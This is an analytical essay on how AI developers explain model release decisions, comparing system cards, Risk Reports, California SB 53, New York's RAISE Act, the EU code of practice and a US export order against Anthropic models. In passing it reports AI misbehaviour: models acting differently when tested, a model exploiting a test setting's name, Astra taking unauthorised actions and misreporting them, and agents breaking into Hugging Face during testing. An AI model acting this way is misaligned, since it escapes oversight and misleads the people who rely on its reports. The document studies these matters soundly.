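Anthropic's system cards make more use of comparison. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. To assess the risk that the model might pursue harmful aims of its own, it compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release and for which it had rated this risk as "very low". It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits.

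Such an argument can be sound, and it saves work, because a developer that has justified releasing a stronger model needs less justification for a weaker one with similar behavior and safeguards. But a reader who wants to check the argument has to read the earlier model's documents, and if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may also be wrong about Opus 5.

The two releases also have to offer similar access. In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. But only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.8 was for general use, so the comparison alone can't justify the wider release. The Opus 5 argument avoids this problem because Fable 5 was already available to the public.

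A critic on the forum LessWrong objected to the Opus 4.8 card on other grounds. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines whether Anthropic's tests measure what they are supposed to. The model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested, and the AI systems that grade its behaviour closely resemble it and might share its blind spots. The card also reported that the model had become easier to attack when operating a computer, a problem the critic thought Anthropic hadn't properly addressed. The critic argued that the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence allowed, but didn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

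Ratings in words are hard to hold a company to. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 relied on a rating of "very low" for the risk of misalignment, and its September card for Opus 5.5 rated that risk "low". In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. From the wording alone, readers can tell that the company has become less confident, but not by how much, or how high the risk would have to be before Anthropic held a model back.

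### What Risk Reports added

Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2* of online notes on the Mythos Preview card, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on the overall risk. It also introduced regular Risk Reports. Unlike a system card, which covers one new model, a Risk Report covers all of the company's models together. When a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how it changes the last report's conclusions. Anthropic could release Opus 4.8 without a new Risk Report because it had already concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier.

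In one way, Anthropic now has more to explain. Under a fixed threshold, it only had to argue that a model stayed below that threshold. In a Risk Report, it has to add up the risks from different sources and defend the total. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit this kind of aggregation.

The reports also address whether the benefits justify the risk. A Risk Report that Anthropic issued when Claude Opus 4.6 was its latest model has a section on the benefits of the company's work at the frontier and another that reviews its past decisions about development and deployment. According to the contents list, the discussion of benefits runs from page 87 to page 90. The overall weighing of risks and benefits, the review of past decisions, and the appendices all start on page 91, so the weighing and the review, which are the parts closest to a statement of reasons, take up about a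 page between them.

Anthropic had tried out the format in 2025 with a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' wishes. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic removed some passages before publication, but showed them to an internal review team and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

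The August 2026 Risk Report, also redacted, convinced Zvi Mowshowitz that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, as he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The 186-page document contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. On balance it left him moderately reassured, provided that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't determine from the report alone. He reacted much as the people in the vaccine experiment did, who trusted health authorities more after hearing bad news from them.

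The move away from thresholds also makes release decisions harder to check. Anyone can compare a score with a published limit, but assessing an overall judgement requires working through the argument for it. According to the notes on the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low involved judgement calls, because many of the tests had become too easy for the model. When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the score shows that it is above the test's range, but not how far above. Keeping the old policy wouldn't have avoided this problem, because Anthropic would still have had no good way to tell which side of the thresholds the model was on.

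### Decisions to hold a model back

Developers have less reason to explain why they have not released something, because they have no product to reassure customers about and a detailed explanation might embarrass them or help attackers. In three cases from 2026, the amount that the company itself explained varied a good deal.

OpenAI explained its delay of Astra as it happened. On 7 August it told a news outlet that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also published a notice that repeated the threshold and described its evaluations as preliminary. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in training its latest models for release and said that its largest planned training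 run was still on hold. It gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible rating as the reasons, and estimated that monitoring now used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September OpenAI reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. Readers learned why the work had stopped and what had changed before it resumed, but they couldn't check whether the changes were adequate.

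Anthropic went further in April, when it published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It had never before published a card without making the model generally available (*Section 1* of the online notes). The card's abstract describes the model as the company's most capable to date (Anthropic, 2026). The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, so Anthropic limited it to partners who would use it for defence. The company also, for the first time, reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it.

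Anthropic held the model back because of its cyber capabilities. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy neither required this restriction nor supplied the grounds for it. The decision may well have been prudent, but outsiders couldn't have predicted it from the published policy or used the policy to work out when the restriction should end.

In June, Anthropic released the next model of this class in two forms, with Fable 5 as the one for general use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the delay in October while defending the company against a critic. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports him as saying that Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until it had stronger cyber safeguards in June. He thought the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as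 a result. Amodei had an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, and he was writing long after the event. But the April card had already given the cyber danger as the reason, so he didn't invent that reason for the argument.

The public learned much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October. The model had sometimes done things its user hadn't authorised. There was also concern about how accurately it told users what it had done.

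The next day the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, gathered comments in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what its terms meant, and that outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had missed its safety threshold. He added that the information released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

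People may need detailed reasons even when a company errs on the side of caution. They were already using the original Astra, and OpenAI had justified its release partly by saying that it was good at staying within its authorised scope. If GPT-6.1 did worse than Astra on the same tests, OpenAI caught a fault in a new model and Astra's users have little to worry about. If it did about as well and OpenAI had raised its standard, they might reasonably ask whether Astra would pass today. They could have distinguished between these cases if OpenAI had published one score for each model, along with the required score.

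### A standard that the company can rewrite

The Heron example assumed that the developer would keep its promised limit. But real developers write their own frameworks and can change them, which is perhaps the most obvious objection to judging a release by its developer's framework.

Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed its commitment to pause development as well as its reports. Earlier versions had included a pledge to pause if the company couldn't make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its decision to pause can now depend on its rivals' progress, even though a model is just as dangerous when a competitor has a similar one.

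A later, smaller change directly affected a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the old and new wording of the threshold for new weapons. The old version referred to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new version, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the world's best specialists.

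The wording soon mattered in the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold. It may not have crossed the earlier threshold either, but readers who want to know have to apply the old wording themselves, without most of the evidence.

OpenAI, too, said in its August post on the training pause that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current Preparedness Framework and that it would revise the document. It then released Astra under the existing version.

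Companies have good reasons to revise their standards. Tests become less useful as models improve, and some turn out to be faulty. One of the biology tests that OpenAI retired asked the model to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without telling it how many there were. Some versions of the model saw the words "single_true" in the name of a setting in the test software and worked out that there was only one. If a company kept using that test for consistency, its results would not reliably measure skill in biology.

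A company that changes a standard can easily show others whether the change helped it. OpenAI did this with the biology tests by reporting Astra's results on both the old and the new ones. When Anthropic rewords a threshold, it could do the same by judging the next model under both versions and publishing both conclusions. Matching conclusions would show that the rewording made no difference for that model. If they differ, the company has to explain why it now accepts a model that would have crossed the old threshold.

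Developers also revise their records of decisions. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card to remove a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after the launch, because it had set up the test wrongly. Both companies list such changes at the front of the card, so readers can see that the text has changed. Without this list, a reader who found an error might later find it gone, with no sign that it had been part of the case for release.

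### How much other companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than some of their competitors, and the two differ in how much they publish. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, it published only a brief overview of its safety tests and omitted many of the results, as Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages, though he noticed that it also lacked several results. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), he called OpenAI's card for an earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Mowshowitz is one reader with strong opinions, and a longer card doesn't always explain a decision better.

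The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies more systematically. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on how many of 100 specific pieces of information it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release.

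Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The index also covers more than reasons for release, so a company can earn most of the points by describing its data, computers and customers without explaining why it thought a model was safe enough. IBM's high score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers ask about, which makes it harder for others to claim they can't, but it doesn't show that IBM gives better reasons for release than Anthropic or OpenAI.

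A model card published weeks after a model's release also can't help anyone who has to decide on launch day whether to use the model. This happened several times in 2025, before some of these publications became legally required. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told TechCrunch that it considered the model experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). But the public could already use the model, and its risks depend more on who has access than on what the company calls the release.

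xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. Researchers at rival companies criticised the launch. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, it had evidence at launch and hadn't shared it, which left the public with a bare assurance from an adviser.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. That could be a good reason, because a model weaker than those already on sale may add little risk. Anthropic made a similar argument from comparison for Opus 4.8, but it published the tests behind its comparison. OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 fell below the frontier, then used that decision as a reason not to publish the evidence for it.

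## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. The law defines "frontier" by computing power, so OpenAI could no longer skip a report there just by saying that a model is below the frontier, as it did with GPT-4.1. New York's RAISE Act will impose almost the same duty from 1 January 2027. Under both laws, developers must tell the public what their tests found. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to explain why they went ahead with a release, but the explanation goes to officials.

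### What California makes public

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties relevant here apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies safeguards, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The act counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological,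 radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. Much of the report is routine information, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

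The developer of Heron, the invented model that solved 14% of its intrusion tasks, could comply without giving a full statement of reasons. Its framework would include the 20% limit, and its report would include the 14% result and mention the outside firm that repeated the tests. The developer wouldn't have to explain why 20% was the right limit, how it allowed for sampling error, or who approved the release.

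When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, the act requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company therefore has to explain why it changed a limit, but not why it concluded that a model was under that limit. The wording also doesn't clearly stop a company from loosening a limit, releasing a model under the new one and publishing its justification four weeks later. A company that regards a rewording as a clarification, as Anthropic did with its CB-2 threshold, might conclude that the change wasn't material and needed no justification.

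A developer must publish the report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. Google's explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still "experimental" would not excuse it from reporting now if the model was large enough to fall under the act. Giving selected partners access also counts, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish a report on Claude Mythos Preview, though a much shorter one than the card it released. The act did not require OpenAI to publish anything about GPT-6.1 Astra if it shelved the model before any outsider could use it.

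### False statements and missing results

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

"Misleading" could cover some omissions. If Heron's developer published the model's 14% score but not the 30% it scored with better tools, the report could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true. If the developer had run the test with better tools under its framework, the report would also leave out a result that the act requires.

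Someone still has to find out about the missing test. To help with this, the act bars a developer from punishing staff who assess or manage safety risks for reporting that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but not to a journalist.

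Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large". The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that published no transparency report would break the act but not face the penalty.

### What California keeps to itself

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. These summaries are the main way the state learns about models that a company uses but hasn't released.

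The public can't obtain the summaries because the act exempts them from California's public-records law, along with reports of serious incidents and reports from employees. The exemption covers each document in full, so a requester can't argue for the release of harmless passages. The legislature reasoned that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a better reason for withholding some passages than for withholding whole documents.

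From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The act doesn't require even an aggregated account of the internal-use summaries.

Developers may file fewer incident reports than people expect. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only cases where someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, and it is arguable whether the incident meets the rest of the definition.

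### Explained redactions

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The description lets readers see that something is missing and judge whether the stated reason is plausible. Because the developer keeps the original, the Attorney General can ask for it.

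The rule on explaining redactions has a gap. The act requires only summaries of assessments and results, so a developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without redacting anything or having to explain the omission. Readers see no sign that anything is missing. If the omission is misleading, the ban on false statements may apply, but a violation of that ban is much harder to prove than a missing explanation.

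No official has to approve a redaction, and the act gives readers no procedure for contesting one. Anthropic did more than the act now requires when it let METR review the redactions in its 2025 risk report.

SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. If a federal testing agreement forbade a company to reveal the testers' findings, the company could argue that it doesn't have to include them in its transparency report.

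### The EU's demand for reasons

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets rules for the release decision itself, going further than California's act, which makes a developer follow its framework but doesn't require it to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Under Commitment 4 of the code's safety chapter, a signatory must sort each main risk into measurable tiers based largely on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. It can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

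The company still chooses the tiers. It must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, so it cannot set a limit on launch day. But it may already know most of the test results by that deadline.

The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for proceeding and the conditions that would undermine them. Heron's developer might write that its argument fails if anyone gets the model to solve more than 20% of the tasks. If a researcher later reached 22%, the developer would have to update its report within a reasonable time. For its most capable models, a developer must normally send an updated report every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

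The AI Office doesn't approve the release, and a company may submit its report on the day it releases the model. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for the release. The test results and samples can follow later. This order is sensible because a company that must give its reasons at launch has less chance to come up with them afterwards.

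The report must also disclose whether a government or another outside body influenced the decision. If US officials asked an American company to restrict a model's release and the request shaped its decision, the company would have to tell the AI Office, unless national security law required it to remove that passage from the report. The European regulator might then learn of a request that the American public had not heard about.

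The public gets at most an edited summary, which can leave out the reasons for going ahead. Unlike a developer in California, a signatory doesn't have to describe or justify what it removes.

A developer need not publish a summary for a model that meets the code's test for being "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Anthropic made an argument of this general kind when it said that Claude Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Claude Fable 5. If such an argument met the code's criteria, the company would have to justify the comparison to the AI Office, but might not publish anything.

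### Signatories and confidentiality in the EU

Companies must comply with the AI Act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although signing isn't conclusive proof. Other companies have to show compliance another way. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

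Article 78 of the AI Act governs what officials do with the reports. It requires the Commission, and anyone else who applies the Act, to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. They must also protect public and national security and the conduct of inspections and investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties bind the people who receive a report, so a developer can still publish its own reasons. A signatory has already written its reasons down, so it can't cite the effort of writing them as grounds for not publishing.

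On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a company, but must say why it wants them and when they are due. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answers that are wrong, incomplete or misleading. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests or the answers, so a company could defend a release to officials for months without the public knowing.

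### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 nearly word for word. Developers must publish the same information when they deploy a model and may redact it on the same grounds. They must explain any redactions and keep the originals for five years. Summaries of internal risk are again confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

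The New York law is stricter in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The maximum penalty for a large developer rises to $3 million after a first violation. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months.

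New York's regulator can add to the rules, which may be the more important difference. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. It could in principle make developers publish their reasons for release without a new statute, though a company might well argue in court that this went beyond the office's powers. The office's annual reports, which start in 2028, may also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's reports have no comparable provision.

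New York has already opened a registration portal. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, and that an Illinois law, also due to start in 2027, adds independent audits.

New York can share confidential reports with other public bodies, and the reports remain exempt from its records law. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states exchange them through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials, but not the public, could then compare what a developer had told each state.

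The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or only a result? | Results; a reason only for changing the framework | Detailed reasons for going ahead, but only to the AI Office | Results; a reason only for changing the framework |
| Who receives it? | The public; internal-use summaries go only to the Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases | The public; internal-use summaries go only to DIGIT |
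| When? | By deployment; internal-use summaries normally every three months | By market launch; some of the evidence up to 15 business days later | By deployment; internal-use summaries normally within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| What may the developer withhold? | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards, with no duty to explain | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation |
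| Who can challenge the withholding? | The Attorney General | The AI Office, which holds the full report; outsiders can ask EU bodies for access | The Attorney General; the act gives private parties no right to sue |

### What a report on internal use should contain

All three sets of rules require developers to tell a government something about the models they use internally, but largely leave open what they must say. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three colleagues propose what to include. They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining a company's core systems. A model counts even if customers can use it too, because the danger comes from what the company lets it do.

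They sort the information into four groups and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each:

| Subject | What the developer would report | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and their share of internal computing | Outsiders see sudden jumps in ability and how fast research is becoming automated | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work |
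| Usage | The tasks, how long models work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems experts review | Outsiders can judge how much damage an error or sabotage could do | Rivals learn how the company works, and critics may object to weak oversight |
| Safeguards | The monitoring in place, how the company tried to defeat it, and the results of tests for misbehaviour | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, can find them too |
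| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, which behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond | Outsiders can see whether anyone is responsible when something goes wrong | A company may avoid examining itself closely, or excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones |

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a general account and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. A company could wait a short time before revealing which family an internal model belongs to, or report its use of computing power in broad terms. They add that publishing how a model is trained to behave seldom helps an attacker, but describing a particular monitor that catches misbehavior might. They admit that embarrassment is harder to manage, because confidentiality can hide bad practice from the public but not from the regulator.

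If companies won't answer everything, the paper's priorities are:

- which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly.

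Under this proposal, a regulator would learn far more than from a company's assurance that its internal risk is low. For instance, it would see if the share of human review fell from one quarter to the next. But almost none of the questions require a company to explain why it considers the risk acceptable. A company could report that experts review 30% of the changes to its training systems without explaining why that is enough. The question about planned responses comes closest, since it requires a company to decide in advance what it would treat as a problem.

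The proposal also depends on companies being honest. The paper concedes that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because they leave a written record that others could later use against them. This argument is less convincing when a summary goes only to an office that must keep it confidential, because few people could notice a contradiction. For now, the paper lets companies decide what to publish and what to give only to regulators, and they will probably keep the answers that would embarrass them out of the published reports.

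### Enforcement so far

In August 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation doesn't appear to concern a missing or misleading transparency report. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards and published its findings, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

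California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accused it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which fall under general laws that apply to any business. The suit is therefore not a clear test of SB 53, and a court could decide it without ruling on what a developer has to disclose.

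The case concerns conduct that SB 53 leaves mostly out of public view. Bonta alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. A transparency report for a released model needn't cover such tests. OpenAI published an account of the incident, and the state's lawyers can now ask for the internal records behind it. Those records may give outsiders a second account to compare with the company's, as the researchers who studied drug rejections had.

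On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but the RAISE Act's duties don't begin until January. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

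## Government decisions on model releases in the United States in 2026

The California, New York and EU rules make developers disclose information, but they don't make the US government explain its decisions about models. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. By August it had also finished a procedure for reviewing future models, but it did not publish the procedure. Public information about the government's reasons comes mostly from leaked letters, unnamed sources and the companies themselves.

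### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

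Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China and doesn't publish them. This one became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

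Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick mentioned that risk in the letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, so he did give a reason, though a very general one.

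Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Harvard essay adds that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The scope of the order was also hard to reconcile with the stated risk, because the military intelligence rule concerns a particular set of countries, but Lutnick barred nationals of every foreign country, including close allies.

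The letter identified a decision-maker and a legal standard, but it gave no evidence and did not argue that the models met the standard. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other AI models might have similar weaknesses. That guidance would have supplied most of what the letter lacked.

### Competing accounts of the danger

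Anthropic published its own explanation the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but they had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them too. It argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a widely used model, and that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

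Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but its claims were specific enough for experts to dispute, and most experts who commented agreed with the company. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Officials made their case through unnamed sources. A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In this account, the company hadn't taken seriously a request to fix the problem and had lost the government's trust. Officials also claimed that the workaround, which experts at Amazon and five other companies had found, gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That contradicts Anthropic's description of the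 flaw as narrow. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

The officials gave two different reasons, that the models were dangerous and that Anthropic was uncooperative. Better safeguards would address the first, and a promise to behave differently would address the second. In the reported parts of his letter, Lutnick cited neither the workaround nor Anthropic's conduct as grounds, so outsiders couldn't tell which had mattered more.

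*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some in the industry regarded the order as further punishment of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or was an extreme form of caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

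No published evidence shows that the government meant to punish Anthropic. But the 2019 census case showed that officials can give one reason for a decision while acting on another, and that it may take internal records to reveal this. Such suspicions are even harder to confirm or dismiss when officials give hardly any reason in public.

Members of Congress also asked for an explanation in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, which described the order as an apparently significant new use of export controls that raised important questions for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department,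 handled such assessments.

Kessler at least gave this reason on the record and under questioning. But he didn't say what the evaluation had found, and he wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter.

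A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received approval to release it. If that is right, the government reversed itself within three days, which makes the missing evaluation more important. A new finding from Amazon could explain the change, but officials would still need to show why that finding outweighed the earlier tests.

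### Why the controls ended

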